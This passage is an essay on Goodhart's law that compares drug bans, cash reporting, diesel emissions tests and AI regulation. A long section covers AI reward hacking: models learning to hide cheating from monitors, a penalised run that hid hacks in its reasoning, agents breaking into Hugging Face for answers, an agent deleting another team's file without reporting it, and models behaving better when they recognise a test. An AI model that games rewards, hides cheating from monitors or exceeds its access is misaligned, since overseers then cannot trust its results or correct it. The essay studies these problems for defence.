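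Kaplan would keep loss as one measurement and add three more: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working in the labs would check the figures. The new measurements are closer to what people are worried about, but a developer that wanted a low capability score could train its model to do badly on the tests. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI evaluation is especially prone to this sort of problem, because benchmarks feed directly into the training they are supposed to judge.

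A developer can make a capable model score low on an inspector's test, but customers will stop paying for a model that really is weak. General capability is therefore very expensive to give up, and it would probably still track dangerous capability after developers had adapted to every other limit. It also makes the models useful for medicine, science and ordinary work. This fits the claim about remaining correlates, and Altman and Brockman accept both sides of that claim in the same essay, where they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI and ask for limits on how smart it gets.

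## AI models penalised for cheating that can be seen

In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from a program or another model, and neither can check everything the developer cares about. A coding model, for instance, may earn full reward by writing code that passes the visible tests but fails on other inputs. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for earning reward without doing the intended task.

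In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that all but one cheated. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the raw score was about 60% too high.

An obvious remedy is to have a *monitor*, often another model, look for signs of cheating and to withhold the reward whenever it finds any. The penalty is meant to discourage all cheating but falls only on cheating that the monitor detects, so detection is the proxy. A model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor tends to miss. This is a case of adversarial Goodhart, although the model doesn't need to plan anything, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns the reward, including undetected cheating.

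### The nearest unblocked strategy

Well before today's models, writers on AI alignment described a more general version of this problem, which they called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose designers give a powerful AI system the goal of making people happy, and its best plan is to give everyone heroin. If the designers add a penalty for heroin, the system's new best plan is likely to be whatever most resembles the old one without triggering the penalty, such as another drug with similar effects. Penalising that drug leads to a third, as happened when real drug makers responded to lists of banned drugs.

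The argument applies only when a system searches for ways to reach its goal, there are too many options for anyone to check, and nobody can state the real goal exactly. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a designer who penalises the centre can check that no other square works just like it. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a program can recognise a win precisely, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches. One proposed answer is to list permitted strategies instead of forbidden ones, which is roughly what Britain did when it banned all psychoactive substances and exempted a few.

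Another answer is to let the system work out the purpose of the patches. In a well-known example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. A better robot would infer from two or three such rules that it shouldn't break vases at all. Some critics find the example unrealistic, since a child told off for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed, and modern AI systems also generalise from examples. But the owner's complaints fit both the general rule "don't break vases" and the rule "don't break vases when the owner will find out".

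In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required part of each fleet to stay behind the lines as fuel ships. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers made such swaps slower, but their changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new designs, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet.

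Kouremetis found a partial version in current models. Increasingly strict warnings not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from the method named in the first instruction to another, and four models cheated more under at least some of the warnings. But the warnings eliminated about three quarters of the cheating, so most of it did not move elsewhere. The warnings were instructions to finished models, whereas a penalty in training changes the model itself and can act over many thousands of attempts.

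### An accidental penalty at Google

Reasoning models often write about a shortcut before they take it, so their written reasoning is a good place to look for cheating. Developers may be tempted to penalise the cheating they find there. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well.

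The run was small and did not produce Gemini 4 Argon or any other model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measurement | Change during training | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking | Down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% | Their level at the start |
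| Hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All reward hacks at that point |

The 61% figure measures the fall in how often certain words appeared, not a fall in cheating. The last row is a share of reward hacks rather than of all answers, so it doesn't mean that the model silently cheated on more than a third of its tasks.

A rough calculation combines the three measurements. Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start, and the number grew by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement, although total hacking had increased and open hacking had fallen by only a tenth.

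In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, hacking terms stayed about as frequent. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models often find more ways to hack as training goes on, with or without a penalty. One small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Mentioning a shortcut is easy to give up, like feature A in the worked example about manipulators. Such remarks have no value in themselves, but developers lose a useful warning when the remarks disappear and the shortcuts continue.

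### When concealment pays

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses ideas from evolutionary biology to work out when a penalty ends cheating and when it only makes cheating harder to see. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI agent faces a series of tasks, some of which are impossible to do honestly. On each task it can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task can't be done. Cheating counts as "concealed" if the monitor detects it less often than overt cheating, whatever the reason.

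An honest solution earns a reward of 1 and costs effort $e$. On an impossible task, an honest agent gives up and gets 0. Cheating costs $k$, and concealment costs a further $c$. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with a lower probability $d_K$, and the agent gets no reward when it is caught. The average payoffs from overt and concealed cheating are therefore

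$$u_O = 1 - d_O - k, \qquad u_K = 1 - d_K - c - k$$

Concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating when

$$d_O - d_K > c$$

The left side is the amount by which concealment reduces the chance of losing the reward. The right side is what the model loses by giving up the proxy, which here means cheating less visibly.

On an impossible task the honest alternative pays nothing, so cheating stops only if both kinds have a negative payoff. When concealment is the better kind, this requires

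$$d_K > 1 - c - k$$

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, with $k = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$. Overt cheating then yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.55. For concealed cheating to yield less than zero, the monitor would have to detect more than 85% of it, almost three times the current 30%.

The same numbers show how a developer could think a penalty had stopped an agent from cheating when the agent had only learned to hide it. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, 200 of them impossible, and the agent can tell which. Honest work takes 0.3 in effort, so its net reward is 0.7 on each of the other 800. Without a penalty, overt cheating has a net reward of 0.95 on every task, so training leads the agent to cheat on all of them.

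| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the 800 possible tasks | 800 | 0 |
| Cheating on the 200 impossible tasks | 200 | 200 |
| Detected on possible tasks | 720 | 0 |
| Detected on impossible tasks | 180 | 60 |

The penalty works well on the possible tasks, because honest work now earns more reward than either kind of cheating. On the impossible tasks, detections fall by two thirds, but the agent cheats as often as before. A developer who sees only total detections fall from 900 to 60 can't tell how much of the drop comes from less cheating and how much from cheating that goes undetected.

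Often the agent won't know whether a task is possible. If it estimates the chance that a task is impossible at $w$, honest work pays $(1-w)(1-e)$ on average, and concealed cheating pays more once $w$ exceeds

$$w_1 = 1 - \frac{u_K}{1-e}$$

In the example, this threshold is about 21%. An agent that can't distinguish the tasks at all gives them all the same estimate. If 200 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, honest work yields 0.56, slightly more than concealed cheating, so the agent works honestly on all of them. If 220 are impossible, honest work yields 0.546, slightly less than concealed cheating, so the agent cheats on all 1,000.

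Raising the penalty may not help. If the developer also charges a fine $\varphi$ for each detection, and the monitor wrongly flags honest behaviour with probability $f$, then cheating stops on impossible tasks only if

$$\varphi(d_K - f) > u_K$$

In this example, if the monitor raises no false alarms, the fine must be more than 1.8 times the reward to deter concealed cheating. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest runs, the fine must be more than 2.75 times the reward, and some honest runs are fined. If the monitor flags honest work as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough. A fine also increases the advantage of concealed cheating over overt cheating. The developer can't work out the right fine from the monitor's detections, because they don't show how much cheating it misses.

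A penalty may also appear to work for some time before it fails. Concealed cheating might be very rare when the penalty starts, and it can spread only after it occurs in training. In the simplest version of the model, concealed cheating takes twice as long to overtake overt cheating if it starts out a million times rarer instead of a thousand times rarer. Hochberg compares this to antibiotic and pesticide resistance.

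Impossible tasks are not rare. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and searched for the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The incident mostly shows what agents may try when they keep working on tasks they can't do. Hochberg notes that it does not establish that training against a monitor had favoured concealment.

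### Removing the reward, or paying for an honest report

Developers could instead fix the test so that cheating earns no reward, whether or not anyone notices it, for example by adding the missing checks to a coding task. The net reward is then $-k$ for overt cheating and $-c-k$ for concealed cheating, or −0.05 and −0.15 in the example. Concealment now only lowers the net reward, and honest work does at least as well as giving up, which takes no effort. Similarly, the move from laboratory to road tests for cars left manufacturers with much less to gain from recognising a test.

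However, if developers fix only the flaws their monitors reveal, the remaining flaws will be those the monitors can't detect, so repairs can also end up favouring hidden cheating. Hochberg therefore recommends auditing training tasks as well as waiting for detections, and scoring solutions on tests the model has never seen. Attempts to cheat may also fade slowly after a repair, because the agent loses little when an attempt fails.

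The other alternative keeps the penalty but pays an agent $r$ for reporting that a task can't be done. To discourage false reports, the developer checks a share $\sigma$ of them and pays nothing for those that turn out to be wrong. If the agent thinks a task is impossible with probability $w$, a report pays on average

$$r[1-\sigma(1-w)]$$

On a task that is certainly impossible, this is just $r$, so $r$ must be more than the 0.55 that concealed cheating earns. A developer therefore has to give an agent that has not solved the task more than half the reward for solving it. OpenAI announced a similar change after the July incident. Its graders will also reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

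In the example, with a payment of 0.6, the best share of reports to check is about 11%. The agent then works honestly if it thinks the chance that a task is impossible is below 21%, and files a report if it thinks the chance is higher. If the developer checks fewer reports, the agent starts to report tasks that it could have solved. If the developer checks more, reporting doubtful tasks becomes less attractive, and the agent goes back to concealed cheating on them. Even at 11%, the agent reports every task it isn't confident about, including some that are possible. The developer also can't calculate the best share without knowing $d_K$.

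Timing also mattered when Hochberg simulated a single neural network that learned all the tasks together. When the reward for reports was introduced at the same time as the penalty, reports failed to replace concealed cheating by the end of training in about half the runs with a basic training method, and in every run with Adam, a very common method. This is probably because false reports on solvable tasks received less reward than honest work, which taught the network to report less often in general. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented the failure in nearly all runs.

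### What experiments have found

Hochberg derives these conditions from assumptions about payoffs, and they are exact only within the mathematical model. Nobody has measured how hard concealment is for a language model or used such measurements to test the conditions. In the Kenyan phone experiment, by contrast, the researchers chose a rule only after estimating how hard it was for people to change each habit.

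Hochberg reviews nine experiments, including one with digital organisms. In three, training or selection against detected misbehaviour made it harder to detect without ending it. The other six compared training conditions, and misbehaviour became hidden or moved elsewhere under some of them, such as a less accurate monitor or longer training. In one of these six, Baker and colleagues penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning. Early in training, though, it was more capable than a model trained without the penalty. A developer who does not penalise the reasoning may therefore have to accept a weaker model to get more useful warnings of cheating. OpenAI has made a similar choice by letting training samples flagged by its misalignment monitors keep their rewards.

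Hochberg also reanalysed published results from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which trained coding models under different penalties. It penalised models according to the score of a *probe*, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Each model could pass a visible test while failing others that the researchers had withheld. The table counts runs in which the pass rate fell by more than 30 percentage points once the withheld tests were included.

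| Strength of the penalty | Runs | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 13 (14%) |

Runs with stronger penalties had fewer of these failures, which is evidence against the view that penalties generally backfire. The result doesn't contradict Hochberg's conditions, because a penalty can restore honest work on tasks that a model is able to do. The runs also differ from the mathematical model because the researchers applied each penalty throughout training rather than in response to a failure they had found.

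A low probe score was still poor evidence of honest work. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with a low score, and 75 of those had a gap above 10 points. Hochberg then checked the study's scores from the original model, before any of this training. Those scores identified 42 of the 75 but missed the other 33. The withheld tests were much more informative because a program written only to satisfy the visible test will usually fail them. Like feature D in the worked example, such a failure is hard to avoid for a model that cheats in this way and relatively uncommon for one that solves the problem.

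Withheld tests have limits. A small gap may only mean that a model failed both kinds of test, and the runs that passed both probe checks typically solved 43% of the tasks. For many tasks, such as giving advice or doing open-ended research, nobody knows how to write a test that settles whether the work was good.

Where such tests are unavailable, a developer can compare the training monitor with a second monitor not used in training. Suppose the second monitor would detect 80% of the concealed cheating in the earlier example. After the penalty, it would flag 160 of the 1,000 tasks, compared with 60 for the training monitor. If the penalty had ended the cheating, and neither monitor raised false alarms, both would flag none. Agreement between the monitors is less informative, because both may miss the same cheating. Disagreement can also come from different error rates, so the developer has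 to measure those first.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, including one for reward hacking. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

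| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's count also includes behaviour other than attempts to fool a scoring system. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. Small differences between models may be due to chance, because if each scenario has one variant, a model gets 125 runs and a single run accounts for 0.8%. The difference between about 1% and more than 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

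The tracker's rates don't show what caused them. A developer might get a low rate by repairing its training tasks, penalising detected cheating or rewarding honest reports. The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. The two Claude models have the same rate in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark.

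Some models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In one environment, peralice began the instructions with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment with a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but a model might still recognise an unfamiliar test, as the software in the diesel cars detected laboratory tests.

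## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, changing the proxy was easier than giving up the target behaviour. The cases differ in which features still accompanied the behaviour after the proxy changed, and in how hard it would be to ban or measure those features.

| Case | Target behaviour | First proxy | How agents adapted | What still correlated | Cost of banning or measuring that |
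|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online community | Covert manipulation | Harmless habits that arouse suspicion | Dropped the easy ones (predicted, not observed) | Confident answers; repeating a corrected error | Fewer confident members; witnesses who compare conversations |
| Cash deposits | Money laundering and tax evasion | Deposits above $10,000 | Split the deposits | An illegal or undeclared source | Investigators' time; honest businesses' privacy |
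| New drugs | Selling harmful drugs | Names on a list | Made unlisted drugs | Effect on the mind | Alcohol, coffee and medicines, unless exempt |
| Diesel cars | Pollution on the road | Laboratory emissions | Detected the test or prepared for it | Emissions on the road | Portable equipment |
| Phone use in Kenya | None (the goal was to pay by income or another trait) | Calls and texts | Changed the habits that paid | Calls, though weakly | Mistaken payments of a few dollars |
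| AI chips and models | Military or dangerous uses of AI | Chip speed and links; training compute | Nvidia redesigned its chips; training methods improved | Memory speed; general capability | Chip sales; useful AI |
| Reward hacking | Earning reward without doing the task | Cheating that a monitor detects | Cheated less visibly in some runs | Failing withheld tests | Writing the tests, where anyone knows how |

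The entry on training methods fits slightly less well than the others, because developers had good reasons to improve their methods even without a threshold.

### Why a correlate remains

The most durable correlates are those the target behaviour can't occur without, because no penalty can make people drop the correlate and keep the behaviour. For example, a car can't pollute a street without emitting exhaust there, and money laundering requires money from a crime.

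Other correlates remain because people would lose something by giving them up. A guru who stopped giving confident answers, for instance, might lose followers. This kind of correlate can weaken over time because people find easier substitutes. For example, fast links between chips mattered less once DeepSeek's engineers had learned to train a model with slow ones.

A correlate can also remain informative because the agent doesn't know that anyone is using it. In Kenya, people who couldn't see the rule mostly didn't change their behaviour in the direction that would have earned them more. Volkswagen's software lowered the cars' emissions in laboratory tests but not on a Californian motorway. The same effect can occur with an AI model even if the model knows nothing about the monitor, because training doesn't favour cheating that escapes a monitor if the monitor never affects the reward. But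 ignorance rarely lasts, because people learn about a feature when someone punishes them for it, and a monitor loses this advantage once a developer trains against it.

How much harm a ban would do is a separate question, and it depends on what the feature is worth to people who don't engage in the target behaviour. A feature stays correlated with that behaviour because offenders need it, and banning it does more harm if honest people need it too. The two needs go together when the feature benefits both groups in the same way. Confidence attracts students to a good teacher as well as followers to a manipulator. People buy both beer and nitazenes for their effect on the mind, and the general capability that makes an AI model dangerous also makes it useful in a hospital. These cases fit the suspicion that the correlates that remain are the ones a society would suffer most from banning, although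 Britain largely avoided this problem with drugs by exempting the few products it wanted to keep.

On-road emissions are the clearest exception. Carmakers saved fuel and urea by letting nitrogen oxides out of the exhaust, but nobody values the nitrogen oxides. Limiting them costs the maker of a clean car little beyond the cost of testing. Withheld tests are similar, since an honest programmer gains nothing from code that fails on new inputs. Memory speed is a weaker exception, since AI companies value it highly but few other people would miss it.

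The Kenyan phone habits don't clearly fit either pattern, and cash is even harder to classify. Banning illegal sources of money doesn't burden honest shopkeepers, who have no use for them, and the law already bans the crimes that produce the money. But investigators can't see where the cash came from, just as few people can catch a guru repeating a corrected error.

A good correlate may go unused because it is hard to observe, even when a ban on it would do no harm. Better instruments can solve this problem, as they did with cars. But observation can itself harm honest people. To learn where all cash came from, a government would have to inspect the accounts of every corner shop, and many people would consider that worse than some undetected laundering.

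### When adapting to a rule is an improvement

A driver who stays sober to pass a breath test has adapted to a proxy, but also drives better. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate this from gaming. If $Y$ is the quality the rule-maker cares about, the improvement that a rule $f$ produces is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

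where $Y_{\text{after}}$ is that quality once people have responded to the rule. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming, in which people change the rule's verdict and leave the quality as it was.

Their example is a company that screens software engineers by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers. Or good engineers may just like to contribute, in which case an applicant who contributes more to impress the company learns nothing. The company's records would show that better engineers contribute more in both situations, but the rule improves skill only in the first.

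Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Their argument considers a procedure that, for any data and any costs of changing features, either finds a rule that produces improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Such a procedure could test whether contributions cause skill. If the costs let applicants change only their contributions, it would find a rule that raises skill if and only if contributions cause skill. One such test for each pair of linked features would reveal the direction of causation, which records alone generally can't do. The procedure must therefore contain causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment.

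The proof assumes that people respond at least roughly in their own interest, and that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. It shows that correlations alone are not enough to design good incentives, not that designing them is impossible.

A rule can also produce improvement by using a feature that has no effect on the outcome the rule is meant to improve. Getting a higher exam mark doesn't improve a student's algebra, but students will learn algebra if that is the easiest way to raise their marks. Similarly, a low reading on a road test doesn't clean the air, but it works as a target because the easiest way to get one on any ordinary trip is to leave the emission controls on. Whether a feature is a cause is therefore a poor test of whether a rule invites gaming, and the rule-maker also has to know which changes are easy to make.

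Rules based on causes still have an advantage when conditions change. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that their errors stay within a bound as the population shifts, whereas rules that exploit accidental correlations risk being gamed. People who adapt to a rule based on causes may also end up better off.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can draw effort into the activity the rule-maker wants. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. An hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If marks rise in proportion to effort, the two grading schemes below have opposite effects:

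| Use of one hour | Test points | Homework points | Gain if only the test counts | Gain if each counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheat on the test | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Copy homework | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The student cheats if only the test counts, but studies if both marks count equally, even though studying is the slower way to raise either mark. In this example, studying is at least as good as the alternatives whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

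In general, some set of weights makes studying the best choice if it would take more than an hour of dishonest work to match what an hour of study does for both marks. Here the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so such weights exist. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, 40 minutes of dishonest work in total would match it, and no scheme in which higher marks always help could make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such scheme works, a weighted sum does too. They assume that the student has a fixed amount of effort to spend and that the teacher knows exactly how effort turns into marks.

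This explains why adding a second measure can make up for a poor one. Honest work should raise both, while each trick raises only one. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in at its door, but better food brings in both good reviews and customers. It also explains why impossible tasks cause so much trouble in AI training. Honest work on them scores nothing on any measure, so no reweighting of the measures can reward it.

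### When people differ in how well they game

Almost half a century after the Sydney paper, Charles Goodhart returned to his law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). Hennessy and Goodhart consider a statistician who fits a prediction rule to data from people who had no reason to manipulate it. The statistician then publishes the rule, and the next group of people manipulate their data in response. If the statistician ignores this, the predictions are biased upwards, and larger weights make the bias worse.

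The right correction depends on what makes manipulation difficult. If the difficulty depends on the absolute size of the change, as in the Kenyan cost model, the statistician can just lower the constant. If it depends on the percentage change, as it may for company accounts, the statistician has to lower the weights.

Suppose a lender's old records justify 1.2 points for each £1 million of true profit. Companies overstate their profit by a percentage proportional to the weight, which is the number of points the lender gives per £1 million of reported profit. If the weight is 1.2, they overstate it by 24% and get almost 1.5 points per £1 million of true profit. If the weight is 1, they overstate it by 20% and get the 1.2 points that the records justify.

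The lender's predictions are now accurate, but companies still pay accountants to exaggerate their profits. A company that reported its true profit would get only 1 point per million, so it exaggerates to keep up with the others, even though this fools nobody. A statistician who cares only about prediction ignores the money wasted on accountants, and so chooses larger weights than would be best for society. Hennessy and Goodhart find that averaging several models reduces the waste.

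Their correction works because the statistician knows how hard it is to manipulate the data and because it is equally hard for everyone. Frankel and Kartik (2019) drop the second assumption in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by their text. A site can score high because it is more relevant, or because its owner is more skilled at raising its ranking or cares more about doing so.

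In their model, relevance is $\eta$, gaming ability is $\gamma$, and the search engine puts a weight $\beta$ on the score it observes, which is

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where $m$ measures how easy the score is to manipulate. In the simplest case, $m$ is 1, and relevance and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally. If the search engine also corrects for the average amount of gaming, its expected squared error is

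$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between sites. The second comes from differences in gaming and rises steeply as the weight increases.

| How the search engine chooses the weight | Weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits the rule to clean data | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits until the rule stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
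| Minimises the error after gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A rule that fits the clean data perfectly can turn out no better than one that ignores the data. Repeated refitting helps a great deal if it converges, but it still leaves the weight too high because each refit treats the current amount of gaming as fixed. A search engine that commits to a lower weight reduces the amount of gaming.

That commitment is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.59, sites game less and the score becomes more informative, so an analyst who recalculated the weight from new data would get 0.74. Adopting that weight would increase gaming again. Competition makes restraint even harder, since a bank that underuses credit data will lose business to banks that don't.

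Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, find that as people gain more from a high score, the score reveals more about how well they can game it and less about what they would have done anyway. Showing the score to more observers can therefore make it less useful to those who already had it. If landlords start to check credit scores, for example, people have more reason to work on their scores, and banks may learn less from those scores.

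Both results depend on the ability to game a score being worthless to the person who reads it. A natural experiment in Brazil suggests that this ability is sometimes valuable. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied a national school exam that federal universities adopted for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017, so similar students took the same exam with very different stakes. When the exam began to decide university places, the gap in scores between private and public schools widened by about 10%, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing more. But the correlation between scores and whether students stayed at university and graduated also rose, by roughly 10% to 30%.

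The private students' gains covered a wide range of skills, and were larger in those that best predicted success at university. Preparing for a broad exam apparently requires, or builds, some of the qualities that universities want. Raising the stakes still made access more unequal, and the results on later earnings were inconclusive. But a rule-maker shouldn't assume that every response to an incentive makes the measure less informative.

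The advice to reduce weights also has an exception. In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennessy consider borrowers who can either raise a figure by a fixed amount, at a cost the lender can't see, or leave it alone. If the figure is a strong enough predictor of repayment, the lender does best to *increase* its weight until every borrower manipulates it. The lender can then subtract the same amount from everyone and predict as well as if nobody had manipulated anything, though the borrowers still bear the cost.

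Differences between agents also make it hard to find the worst offenders. In the American Medicare programme, the government pays private insurers more for patients with more diagnoses, and some insurers report diagnoses their patients don't have. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) cites an estimate that this costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer whose patients have a true diagnosis rate of 5% reports 10%, while another, whose patients are sicker and have a true rate of 12%, reports about 14%. An auditor who went by the reported rates would investigate the second insurer, although the first exaggerates far more.

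Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can exactly measure an insurer's willingness to game without knowing the true rate. An auditor can still rank insurers by estimating how each would have reported the same patients. This works only if the records are accurate and capture the relevant differences between patients, and if the insurers face the same payments and costs.

### What a rule-maker can do

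**Measuring something closer to the target behaviour** worked best for diesel cars, and withheld tests do something similar for code. It requires equipment or inspectors, but these may be cheap compared with the harm. The American government spent about $100 million on Medicare audits in 2023, less than a hundredth of the estimated loss. A bigger obstacle may be that the companies concerned don't want the better measure, as with the fuel meters in plug-in hybrids. For a goal such as sincere friendship, nobody has a similarly direct measure.

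**One approach is to ban broadly and exempt what people value.** This can work when the valued uses are few and familiar, as with Britain's law on psychoactive substances, but it also makes useful new products illegal until someone wins an exemption for them. The affirmative defence proposed for structuring is an exemption that a court grants one person at a time, which suits cases where nobody could list the innocent uses in advance. Neither kind of exemption would help an online community much with confident answers, because its members would have to agree on whose confidence was sincere.

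**Rule-makers can give less weight to features that are easy to change.** The Kenyan experiment is the best evidence for this. The resulting rule is somewhat less accurate when people aren't gaming it, and the rule-maker must ignore later analyses that recommend a higher weight. A ban has no weights to adjust, but a regulator can attach milder consequences to a weak proxy. For example, an AI developer has much less reason to evade a compute threshold that leads to an inspection than one that forbids the model.

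**One option is to keep the rule secret or make it unpredictable.** Secrecy helped the standard rule in Kenya, but it tends not to last, and Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that it favours insiders who know how the system works. A criminal law also can't be secret if people are supposed to obey it.

Partial secrecy may avoid some of these problems. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) used artificial data to compare rules by how many people they classified correctly. A rule that did not account for gaming got 62.9% right, and a published rule that did got 88.4%. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with mild ambiguity about which rule applied, and to 99.2% with a little more. The rule in use in the 99.2% case was the same one that had scored 62.9%, so the whole improvement between those two results came from people's uncertainty. Real people may respond to uncertainty less predictably than simulated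 ones.

Randomness can help for a similar reason. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) describes results in which choosing a rule at random beats the lowest number of mistakes that a fixed rule can guarantee. The benefit depends largely on whether people see which rule was drawn before they respond. The objection to secret laws doesn't apply to roadside sensors, because the limit is public and only the time of measurement is unpredictable.

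**Some rule-makers can remove the gain from gaming.** AI developers do this when they repair a flawed training task, though they have to find the flaw first. The Bank of England did it in 1980 by abolishing the corset, which meant giving up the control. In both cases the incentive to game came from the rule-maker's own rewards or charges. Drug dealers profit from their customers and launderers from an earlier crime, so a government that changes its list of drugs or its reporting threshold leaves most of the gain in place.
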